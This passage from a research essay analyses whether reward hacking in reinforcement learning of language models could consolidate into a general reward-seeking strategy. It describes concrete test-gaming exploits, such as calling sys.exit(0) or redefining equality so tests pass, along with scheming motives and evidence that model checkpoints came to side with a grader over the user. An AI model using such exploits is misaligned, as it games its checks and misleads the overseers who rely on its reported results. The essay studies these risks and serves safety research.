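To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. They then trained OLMo with many three-word phrases as triggers. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of outputs at the start and tended to accompany correct answers. With this trigger, accuracy plateaued at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but tended to accompany wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 2% as the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify"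 also tended to accompany wrong answers, but it appeared in only 5.9% of outputs at the start. The model never adopted it, and accuracy reached 89%.

So a false positive that is rewarded every time can still fail to spread if it starts out uncommon and conflicts with the intended task. Reliability also matters. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect verifier, probably because genuine attempts at the problems soon earned more than half the reward.

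Models can also keep using an exploit while solving the task correctly. When the trigger was "Certainly", using a perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly restored the models' accuracy, but they kept using the word, having learned to satisfy both verifiers.

### Leaky tests that models did not exploit

Researchers designed the errors in these experiments, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that were already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, while an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests in five runs and only the tests added in the extended version in five others. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

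The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but this had almost no effect on what the models learned. On held-out problems, models trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained without them, and the study ruled out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. False positives (programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones) made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share also did not grow in two other model families, including in new runs of 800 steps, although the result for one of those families does not rule out a modest rise.

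Some of these false positives were correct programs that the additional tests wrongly rejected. An audit of all 2,821 false positives in the Qwen runs found that about 48% were actually wrong, but Zhang found no signs of deliberate exploits. The most common recurring error produced 55 wrong programs, all different, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Training continued to reward these mistakes, but they did not become a larger share of the models' output.

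Both this study and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* deal with systematic errors, since weak tests accept the same wrong program every time. They differ in how many prompts a single behaviour works on. The word "python" earned the reward on every arithmetic question, so each success made the next one more likely. A mistake that passes weak tests usually works on only one problem. Suppose the tests for finding the largest number in a list use only positive numbers. A program that starts its running maximum at zero passes, but the same mistake earns nothing on a problem about reversing text. Correct programs for the first problem earn just as much, so the reward doesn't favour the mistake there either.

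It probably doesn't matter that the errors in MBPP were natural and those in the arithmetic task were planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the verifier was a language model that naturally tended to accept outputs that sounded like the start of an argument. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another such verifier, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Each of these exploits worked on many different questions.

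Zhang's result also applies only to small models and short problems. A stronger model might find a program that passes the tests for any MBPP problem, such as one that ends the process before the tests run. False positives would then no longer be confined to single problems. Gupta and Joshi point out that there is not yet a theory of exploitable errors like the one for random errors, so no formula predicts when this would happen.

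### Which errors could lead to consolidation

Random errors give a model nothing to consolidate. If J is positive and all the errors are random, no strategy can earn more than the true positive rate, which a model earns by being correct every time. Even a model optimized only for its score would therefore do best by solving the problem. Random errors thus weaken the argument for consolidation, mainly by slowing down whatever the model is learning.

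Reward errors that each affect only one problem most closely resemble the memorized equations in grokking, because learning to exploit one helps only on that problem. To exploit such errors in general, a model would have to predict which incorrect programs would pass each problem's tests. When the model can't see the tests, this is often harder than writing a correct program.

A model can learn an error that runs through a whole environment as it would learn any other rule. In the exit-code environment, `sys.exit(0)` meets the second condition for grokking better than honest programming does, because it earns the full reward even on problems the model can't solve. But this also means that a more general strategy can't earn more reward in that environment.

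Only differences between environments can favor generalization. `sys.exit(0)` earns no reward from a verifier that compares printed answers, and a redefined equality method earns none from a verifier that checks only the exit code. These exploits have no code in common, only the work of finding them. Systematic errors therefore strengthen the argument for consolidation if the flaws differ between environments, and they strengthen it more as the number of environments grows. If all the environments run their tests through the same flawed program, one trick works everywhere and the model does not need to learn how to find others.

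## What still changes the model once rewards are saturated

Suppose a model in the exit-code environment now writes `sys.exit(0)` in every rollout and always passes, so its reward there can't rise any further. A grokking network is in a similar position once it has fitted its training data, but some pressure, often weight decay, keeps changing its weights. The third condition for grokking requires such a pressure, and its source in reinforcement learning is less clear.

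### When every rollout passes

Under GRPO, a group of sixteen rollouts that all pass contributes no reward gradient, because every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable when this happens, so they don't reveal that learning has stopped.

A single failure in a group of sixteen restores the signal. The failure gets an advantage of −3.87, and each of the fifteen passes gets +0.26. Conversely, a single pass among fifteen failures gets +3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, in general, a pass has an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of passes and failures.

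The table applies this to a model in which a single logit controls whether a rollout passes. The supervised column gives the gradient the model would receive if it were trained on passing outputs instead.

| Pass rate | Groups of 16 with no failure | Average GRPO gradient | Supervised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.037 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 98.4% | 0.0039 | 0.001 |

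Near saturation, GRPO's gradient is on average almost four times the supervised one, but it comes from a small share of groups. A supervised example contributes a little every time the model trains on it. At a pass rate of 99.9%, 98.4% of GRPO groups contain no failures and produce no reward gradient, while each of the rest produces a large update. If no samples fail, GRPO has no reward gradient at all.

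In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models only on problems that the models had solved in all eight sampled attempts. GRPO raised the smaller model's average score on eight tests from 28.2 to 28.9, and the larger model's from 35.8 to 38.7. When the researchers replaced two rollouts in each group with deliberately wrong solutions, the scores rose to 31.5 and 41.2. They also added imaginary zero rewards to the calculation, which gives every correct rollout the same positive advantage. This helped the smaller model but left the larger one at 35.9 or lower, so it was less reliable than adding wrong solutions.

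Some training recipes remove saturated prompts. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) skips groups with equal rewards and permanently drops any prompt with a pass rate of at least 90%. The pass-rate rule would remove prompts on which an exploit nearly always works, so those prompts would no longer contribute updates that reinforce the exploit or help replace it.

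### What each remaining pressure favours

Other parts of the training procedure can still change the model when the reward gradient is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a group are equal, the usual GRPO objective reduces to the KL penalty, if the recipe includes one. Recipes may also add weight decay, an entropy bonus or a length penalty.

Most of these depend on the model's outputs, whereas weight decay acts on the weights. In the addition network, weight decay could therefore favour the general circuit over the memorizing one even though both gave the same answers to the training examples. But if a stored exploit and a general exploiting strategy produce the same text with the same probabilities, the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the length penalty do not favour either one. They matter when the outputs differ, for instance because the general strategy involves writing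 out an analysis of the verifier.

**Weight decay** favours small weights, so it could favour a general strategy that needs less weight than all the stored exploits together. The general strategy could need less because a pretrained model can already read code and tests, and the strategy could reuse those abilities. But exploits like `sys.exit(0)` also need little weight, and there may be only a few of them.

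Weight decay might also damage the abilities that a general strategy would reuse, because it pulls every weight towards zero rather than towards its pretrained value. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), stronger weight decay made networks lose pretrained representations sooner.

Weight decay also keeps shrinking the weights once rewards are saturated, without the steady opposing gradient that the loss provides in supervised training. Under GRPO, the weights could shrink until a rollout fails, and the next update would then reinforce whatever passed in the same group. If the other fifteen rollouts all used `sys.exit(0)`, that update would restore the stored exploit. Weight decay therefore supports the argument for consolidation somewhat, but probably not much, especially since it acts very slowly at the usual settings.

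**The KL penalty** favours outputs that were already probable under the reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a prompt x gives an output y with reward r the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta}$$

With a KL penalty, the best policy scales the reference model's probabilities for outputs with the same reward by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose the reference model solves a problem honestly in 20% of rollouts, writes `sys.exit(0)` in 1%, uses a general exploiting strategy in 0.05%, and fails in the rest. With β = 0.1, the best policy almost always passes. About 95% of its rollouts are honest, 4.8% use `sys.exit(0)` and 0.2% use the general strategy, so `sys.exit(0)` is still 20 times as common as the general strategy. The penalty favours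 the general strategy over `sys.exit(0)` only if the reference model already used it more often.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the effect of a KL penalty on a tiny transformer that learned 64 multiplications. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without the penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. A strong penalty kept that share at its original level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty can thus preserve exploits that training would otherwise have reduced.

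Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that even without the penalty, on-policy training also tends to reach the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model in KL divergence. This affects which solution the model reaches, but it doesn't push the model away from that solution once the rewards are equal.

Many runs have no explicit KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent recipes for rule-based rewards drop it because it slows training and may not improve results. The paper proposes penalizing the size of the gradient instead, on the theory that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model loses the reward. This penalty stopped a small model from exploiting a language-model judge on mathematics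 problems. But it also has no effect when every group has equal rewards, because the gradient is then already zero.

**The entropy bonus** favours varied outputs. It could indirectly help a general strategy by making a common exploit crowd out rarer strategies more slowly. However, it doesn't favour general strategies over other alternatives. The bonus typically measures uncertainty about each successive token, so a model can also earn it by varying its wording or adding irrelevant text.

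The KL penalty and the entropy bonus can still act on a saturated group, unless the software filters them out. A filter can remove both terms, along with the reward term, for groups with equal rewards, and weight decay may then be the only thing still changing the model. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried such a filter in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They found that the two terms together helped on problems the model often solved, but made training unstable on hard ones. On mixed sets, training was most stable without either term.

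**A length penalty** creates reward differences even when every rollout passes. In the standard form that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct output of length l gets a reward of 1 − γl, where γ is small. Suppose three rollouts in a group of four use `sys.exit(0)` and take 20 tokens, while the fourth writes a 2,000-token analysis of the verifier and also passes. With γ = 0.0001, the rewards are 0.998 for each short rollout and 0.8 for the long one. The advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, as large as if the long rollout had failed. Making γ a hundred times smaller would hardly change them, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

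A length penalty therefore weakens the argument for consolidation wherever the general strategy requires more text than a stored exploit. It also favours `sys.exit(0)` over a program that solves the task, because `sys.exit(0)` is shorter. It would favour a general strategy only if the model could work out what the verifier accepts without writing out the analysis.

**Occasional failures** push the model towards whichever strategy passes most reliably. If a stored exploit fails in 1% of rollouts and the general strategy fails in 0.1%, training slowly favours the general strategy. In an unchanging environment, though, the stored exploit may well be more reliable, because analysing a verifier involves several steps that can go wrong, while calling `sys.exit(0)` involves only one.

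### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on one mathematics problem for up to 2,000 steps, continuing after the reward had saturated. Each step used 1,024 rollouts, eight for each of 128 copies of the problem.

Training on a single geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%. Another run, trained only on a problem about finding the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, reached 72.8% and 35.0%.

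Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100 in both one-problem runs, but test scores kept improving. The average score across the six tests rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this "post-saturation generalization".

Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps with the sail problem and 1,800 with the geometry problem. By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. Its solutions to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500.

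However, most of the improvement came early. These are the MATH500 scores for the sail problem, along with the share of answers that put the final result in a box, as requested.

| Step | MATH500 score | Answers with a box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 83.6% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 97.4% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 96.6% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 94.2% |

About nine-tenths of the gain occurred by step 60. In the division experiment, by contrast, the network barely generalized until long after it had fit the training data.

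Learning the format accounts for much of the early gain. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong, the model reached 65.4% on MATH500. That gain is about four-fifths of the gain from rewarding correct answers to the sail problem. But format can't explain the later gain, because the share of boxed answers fell slightly after step 60 while the score rose by 4.2 points.

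### Whether this was grokking

To test whether the improvement was a form of grokking, Wang and colleagues repeated the sail run with different parts of the training objective. The policy gradient is the part that depends on the reward.

| Active parts of the objective | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4% |
| Policy gradient | 71.8% |
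| Policy gradient and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% |
| Policy gradient and entropy bonus | 75.6% |
| All four | 74.8% |

The untrained model scores above 36.0% here mainly because the training software saved it at a different numerical precision. The policy gradient alone produced most of the gain. Weight decay and the KL penalty made almost no difference, whether or not the policy gradient was used. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect is distinct from grokking, which depends strongly on regularization such as weight decay.

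Once rewards were saturated, the model improved little beyond step 150 without the entropy bonus. Adding the bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling more varied rollouts during training added another 0.8. Training with only the bonus improved the score within 20 steps, perhaps by correcting the format, but further training made the outputs random and accuracy fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute the late gains to occasional failures. The entropy bonus keeps the outputs varied, so training accuracy stays slightly below 100%. At 99.5%, about five of the 1,024 rollouts in each step would fail, usually in different groups. A failure that is the only one in its group would get an advantage of −2.65, and the seven passes in that group would get +0.38 each. Measurements from the sail run confirm that the policy gradient did not fall to zero after step 100. Wang and colleagues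 suggest that the entropy bonus leads the model to try new ways of solving the problem while the reward penalizes those that fail, but they leave a rigorous test to future work.

The experiment rules out weight decay as the cause of these gains, but that doesn't fully separate them from grokking, because some networks grok without weight decay. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, a small remaining error drives the late generalization, and occasional failed rollouts play a similar role here. A better reason to distinguish these gains from grokking is that the model in this experiment could already do most of the mathematics and was not replacing memorized answers with a newly learned method. Before training, 57.8% of its answers to the sail problem were 12.7, which is more accurate than the 12.8 the verifier expected.

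Weight decay might also matter in a much longer run. In this experiment, it was too weak to change the weights much in 2,000 steps.

The experiment also shows that rewarding a wrong answer to one problem can lower a model's score on others. When the researchers changed the expected answer to 4, the model learned to give it, and its best MATH500 score was 57.0%. When they used an expected answer the model could never guess, its best score was 64.4%, about the same as training without any reward. The model may simply have learned to reason badly, so this doesn't show that it learned to exploit verifiers.

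### How often a run reaches this state

Such late gains do not always occur. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to get worse within 200 steps in nearly all of Wang and colleagues' setups. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one example worked only for kinds of tasks the model was already good at. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), one-example training often saturated early and then improved the model little.

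Runs with more training problems may not saturate at all. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,209 problems, training accuracy had not saturated after 2,000 steps. Test scores showed no noticeable improvement after about step 1,000 and began to fall before training accuracy levelled off. An ordinary run may therefore end before it reaches the state from which grokking starts. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the first 200 steps of training for several Qwen3 models, with between 34% and 49% of groups still having mixed rewards. In the smallest model, most groups failed completely.

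A single exploit that produces a false positive on every prompt can saturate an environment even if the model can't solve its problems. Other environments may still produce reward gradients, which change weights that the saturated environment also uses. In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues found that problems whose verifier rejected a wrong answer made that answer less likely on the problems that accepted it. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, GRPO raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong by 66 percentage points. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer made a difference when each problem had its own copy of the network.

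A model can keep changing, and even generalize late, after its reward in one environment has saturated. In these experiments, the changes came from reward on remaining failures or other problems, not from a preference for small weights, so we can't assume that the grokking mechanism operates in reinforcement learning. If a general strategy replaces stored exploits, the more likely reason is that the general strategy still earns more reward somewhere.

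## When one general strategy outcompetes many separate exploits

In the addition networks, one circuit replaced thousands of memorized sums because it gave the same answers with smaller weights. The fourth condition for grokking is that a shared solution has some such advantage over many narrow ones. A general exploiting strategy might also need smaller weights than a collection of separate exploits, but in reinforcement learning other factors also affect whether it replaces them.

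### The cost of separate exploits

Suppose that a model has a separate exploit for each of N environments, and that each exploit costs c in squared weight. A general exploiting strategy costs C once, for the ability to analyse verifiers, and a further d per environment, for whatever it has to know about that environment in particular. The separate exploits cost Nc in total and the general strategy costs C + Nd, so the general strategy is cheaper when

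$$N > \frac{C}{c-d}$$

With the invented numbers c = 6, C = 200 and d = 1, the threshold is 200/(6 − 1) = 40 environments. With 30 environments, the separate exploits need 180 units and the general strategy needs 230. With 100 environments, the separate exploits need 600 and the general strategy needs 300. If the general strategy needed 5 units per environment instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 200 environments. If it needed 6 or more, it would always need more in total than the separate exploits.

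Reusable exploits can also remove the threshold. If each exploit works in ten environments, each new environment requires an average of 0.6 more units for the separate exploits but 1 more unit for the general strategy. A thousand environments with the same flaw therefore do little to favour a general strategy.

In supervised training, the number of tasks affects whether a network memorizes or generalizes. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on several kinds of task, including predicting the next ball drawn from an urn (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). A network can memorize the mixtures in its training urns and identify which urn it is seeing, or it can generalize by estimating any urn's mixture from the balls drawn so far. The networks memorized when there were few training urns and generalized when there were many.

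With an intermediate number of urns, the networks generalized first and memorized later, the reverse of grokking, because memorizing gave better predictions on the training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is, with fit mattering more as training continues. The penalty on complexity was weaker in wider networks, which memorized more. If exploits behave the same way, a larger model would need more environments before a general strategy replaced its separate exploits, although it would probably also be better at analysing verifiers.

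Which strategy a network learns also depends on how quickly it learns each one. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that their small transformer switched to generalizing once there were enough tasks for the general circuit to develop faster than the memorizing one, even though the network still had room to memorize. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows a similar dependence on the number of tasks in a simplified mathematical model, where loss on new tasks rose during training on 10 tasks and fell steadily during training on 100.

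### What the reward selects

The reward depends on what a rollout contains, regardless of the weights that produced it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences for an idealized model that mixes several fixed policies. They proved that training on the average reward eliminates every policy that earns less than the best one. Among policies that tie for the best, the most common one keeps increasing its lead, as Lochab and colleagues also found.

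They also built such a mixture in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to respond about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, even though the questions were the same apart from the label. Training selected the Alice policy for its reward on A, and the rest of that policy's behaviour, including refusing B, came with it.

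A patchwork that uses the right exploit in every training environment can get as much reward as a general exploiting strategy. By this result, whichever was more common at the start would win. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives some reason to expect a patchwork. In its controlled experiments on mathematical problems, reinforcement learning taught the model to use whichever of its existing reasoning patterns best suited each problem. A coding model could learn to choose exploits in the same way if it can tell which environment it is in, and different environments often have recognizably different prompts and files.

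A general strategy could gain an advantage over equally rewarded exploits in two ways. It could earn reward in environments where the model has no exploit yet, and reinforcing it in one environment could make it more common in others.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, combines both effects in a simple mathematical model. It divides rollouts into reward-seeking ones, in which the trained model reasons about how to get reward, and ones in which it relies on habits learned for that environment. Reward-seeking is broader than exploiting, since a model can reason about the reward and conclude that it should solve the problem honestly.

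In environment i, let pᵢ be the probability of a reward-seeking rollout. Let sᵢ be the average reward of reward-seeking rollouts (the reward-seeking skill) and ℓᵢ the average reward of the others (the local skill). The expected reward is then

$$R_i = p_i s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i$$

Each of the three quantities depends on an underlying number through the S-shaped function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so that pᵢ = σ(zᵢ), sᵢ = σ(xᵢ) and ℓᵢ = σ(yᵢ). Training moves the underlying numbers. Written as gradient ascent on the reward, with transfer between environments, the equations are

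$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \alpha_z \sum_j T^{z}_{ij}\; p_j(1-p_j)(s_j-\ell_j)$$

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \alpha_s \sum_j T^{s}_{ij}\; p_j\, s_j(1-s_j)$$

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \alpha_\ell \sum_j T^{\ell}_{ij}\; (1-p_j)\,\ell_j(1-\ell_j)$$

In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common where it gets more reward than habit does. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The α terms, which the post calls learnabilities, are how fast each quantity can change. Each T is the share of an update in environment j that carries over to environment i.

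In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local strategy either by starting with higher skill and spreading before the local strategy catches up, or by starting at the same skill and improving fast enough to pull ahead.

Adding environments changes this race. Suppose all environments are alike, and reward-seeking rollouts succeed 80% of the time while the others start at 20%. Suppose also that every update towards reward-seeking transfers fully to the other environments, while local skills don't transfer at all. The local skill in each environment will reach 80% after a fixed amount of practice there, so reward-seeking has limited time to spread. For simplicity, the reward-seeking skill stays at 80%, and z and y are equally learnable. The table shows roughly how many environments reward-seeking needs in order to make up half of all rollouts by then.

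| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 260 |
| 0.01% | 2,600 |

A starting probability ten times lower requires about ten times as many environments. The post's simulations show a similar relationship, roughly a straight line on log-log axes. The post mainly concludes that more diverse training can compensate for a lower starting probability.

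The result depends heavily on transfer. If only a tenth of each update towards reward-seeking carried over to other environments, a starting probability of 0.1% would require about 2,600 environments instead of 260. If local skills transferred as well as reward-seeking, as when `sys.exit(0)` works in every environment, both would speed up by the same factor, so adding environments would favor neither.

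Fixing the number of rollouts per step doesn't change whether reward-seeking outcompetes local skills either. With more environments, each local skill is practised in fewer rollouts, while reward-seeking still benefits from every rollout. But the whole process takes more steps.

These equations describe average updates, so they don't account for the difficulty of sampling a rare strategy. In the experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the outcome depended on how many groups of rollouts were expected to include a success with a new action. Below a threshold, training only strengthened what the model already tended to do, while above it the model learned the new action and also used it under other rules. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single training run could be misleading in either direction.

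The post calls its model a toy and proposes testing it by training language models in which researchers can measure or set the skills and the amount of transfer. Højmark and colleagues found separate evidence that reward-seeking can grow during a real run. They tested checkpoints from a capabilities-only training run of OpenAI's o3. When they taught the model that its grader and another authority, such as the user, wanted opposite things, later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more. They didn't vary the number of environments, so their result can't show whether diversity was responsible.

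### Different motives, same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask more generally what could be driving a model that earns high reward. They treat its behaviour as the product of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it.

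Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. They draw a causal diagram that runs from the agent's actions to the reward, then to the pattern's influence on the deployed model, and then to longer-term consequences. They place each possible motive on the diagram and ask whether pursuing it would also increase the pattern's influence. Three kinds of motive can do this about equally well.

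- **Reward-seekers** pursue the reward itself. Mallen and Shlegeris group them with models that pursue something equally close to being reinforced, under the name "fitness-seekers".
- **Schemers** pursue a goal that lies beyond training, such as long-term power, and seek reward because it helps them survive training with that goal intact.
- **Kludges** are patchworks of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the reward model in another. Each drive has to work only where it is active.

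In the coding example, all three would exploit a faulty test whenever this raised the reward, so their training records could be identical. A reward-seeker and a schemer each have one aim that applies across environments, but they may act very differently after training. So even if a general strategy replaced the separate exploits, the reward would not determine which motive was behind it.

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that new environments put kludges at a disadvantage, because a kludge has no drive suited to a verifier the model hasn't encountered. If the model still knows what would earn reward there, training will reinforce whatever general motive makes it act on that knowledge. Redwood Research's January 2026 post *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a pattern that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations. Reward-seeking gets the same advantage from transfer in the toy model.

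However, they think it plausible that training won't be diverse enough for this to matter. If a developer uses only a few kinds of reward function, a model with a separate drive for each kind might earn full or nearly full reward. New programming problems don't add the needed diversity if the same few procedures score them all.

When several motives earn equal reward, which one the model learns depends on other influences, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. A single general motive may be favoured because it takes fewer parameters to represent than a kludge, or patchwork of narrow habits. Kludges are favoured because they need less computation when the model acts. Schemers have to connect reward to a distant goal, and Redwood Research suggests that any machinery for abandoning reward when it doesn't serve that goal might degrade if training never uses it. But there are many more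 possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which might make scheming more likely. A commenter objected that such counting is invalid without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn.

The order of training can also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second shape. When given a choice between two objects, the agents often kept their preferences from the first stage. If the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value that feature more and valued the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

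By analogy, if a general method of analysing verifiers helps in one environment after another, it could grow stronger and keep new narrow exploits from forming. An exploit that happens to keep working could also block the general method. The agents learned from images of mazes, so this is only weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that two runs with the same environments in a different order could end up with different strategies.

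### Spillover, cost and honest competence

*Physics of RL* assumes that practising a local skill doesn't improve reward-seeking, or vice versa, but describes this assumption as probably unrealistic. For example, a model that has learned how a test framework works can use that knowledge whether or not it reasons about reward. According to the post, if local skill also improved reward-seeking rollouts, but not the reverse, reward-seeking would win more easily.

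Reinforcing the general strategy could also reinforce the separate exploits it finds, which would weaken its advantage. Suppose a model analyses the verifier at length and then writes `sys.exit(0)`. The update reinforces both, so the model may later write the line without the analysis. Once that became a habit, the model would have no reason to analyse that environment again. In a fixed set of environments, a model could therefore rely on the general strategy for a while and still end up with separate exploits. The general strategy would keep its advantage only if new environments kept arriving.

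Commenters on the post also objected that the model includes no penalties. One wanted a penalty for acquiring skill, since this would favour a strategy that is learned once and applies everywhere, whatever its starting probability. This is the cost threshold again. But if the recipe penalizes length, it also penalizes reasoning about the reward. In the toy model both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, so even a small penalty on the longer reasoning would favour habits once the local skills had caught up.

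The same commenter pointed out that a general strategy could depend on local skill. Making an object that always counts as equal requires knowing how Python compares objects, whether the model works out the trick or remembers it. If exploiting each environment mostly takes such knowledge, d is nearly as large as c. The threshold C/(c − d) is then very high, and there is little reason for training to add a general strategy on top of the knowledge.

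Another objection is that diversity could favour honest competence. As the commenter observed, arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Honest programming can earn reward in every coding environment, including those with flawless verifiers, so it should benefit from diversity at least as much as exploiting flaws does.

Suppose a fraction f of environments have a flaw and honest attempts succeed with probability h in every environment. A model that looks for a flaw, always finds one if it exists, and otherwise solves the problem honestly earns f + (1 − f)h on average. A model that is always honest earns h. The remaining incentive to exploit is the difference, f(1 − h).

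| Environments with a flaw | Honest success 30% | Honest success 70% | Honest success 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

When a tenth of the environments have flaws and the model solves 95% of problems, looking for flaws adds only 0.005 to the average reward, which a length penalty could cancel. When half the environments have flaws and the model solves 30% of problems, it adds 0.35. A general exploiting strategy is therefore most likely to spread when the tasks are too hard for the model and the verifiers are poor.

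A small advantage in reward still matters if nothing offsets it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from July 2026, describes a case where honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and an exploit earns 1. If the exploit starts out rare enough, the model learns to be honest first. Further training then slowly moves it to the exploit, which still earns 0.2 more. With small samples, some runs find the exploit early and skip the honest stage.

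Honest output also doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker may behave well without hacking, and that a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering how the reward works. Diversity could produce a model that reasons about its reward everywhere but exploits it only when doing so is worthwhile. This would satisfy the toy model's definition but be hard to distinguish from honest competence in environments with good verifiers.

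### When diversity leads to consolidation

Varied flaws most favour a single general strategy when exploits are hard to reuse from one environment to another. If 50 teams each write their own scoring program and each makes a different mistake, the model needs either 50 exploits or one general way of finding them. The general strategy has a further advantage when the prompt or the files reveal how the scoring works, because the model then needs to store less knowledge about each environment. A continuing supply of new scoring programs would also favour it, since the model wouldn't have time to learn a separate exploit for each one.

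Separate exploits are more likely to last if a few scoring programs cover most of the training, even when the problems vary widely. They also have an advantage if the environments are easy to tell apart, each exploit is short, or the training recipe penalizes long reasoning. Yudelson and Ivanov trained models on varied coding tasks and believe the models acquired a toolkit of exploits. If they are right, a mixture of tasks isn't always enough to produce a general strategy.

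EleutherAI found with GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 that transfer also depends on the model, so the same set of environments could be above the threshold for one model and below it for another.

The fourth condition can therefore hold in reinforcement learning even without a preference for small weights, depending on which environments developers add. Well-verified environments would reduce the share with flaws and give the model more practice at solving tasks honestly, whereas environments with new kinds of flaws would do the opposite.

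## Training length and early stopping

The fifth condition for grokking is that training lasts long enough. Even if the environments favour a general exploiting strategy, a run may end before that strategy takes over. The time needed depends on what drives the change. When weight decay drives it, the time can be estimated from the training settings, and published reinforcement learning runs are shorter than this estimate by factors of hundreds to hundreds of thousands. There is no comparable formula for changes driven by reward, some of which take fewer than 100 steps.

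### A law for the length of the delay

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* relates the delay to the speed at which weight decay shrinks a network:

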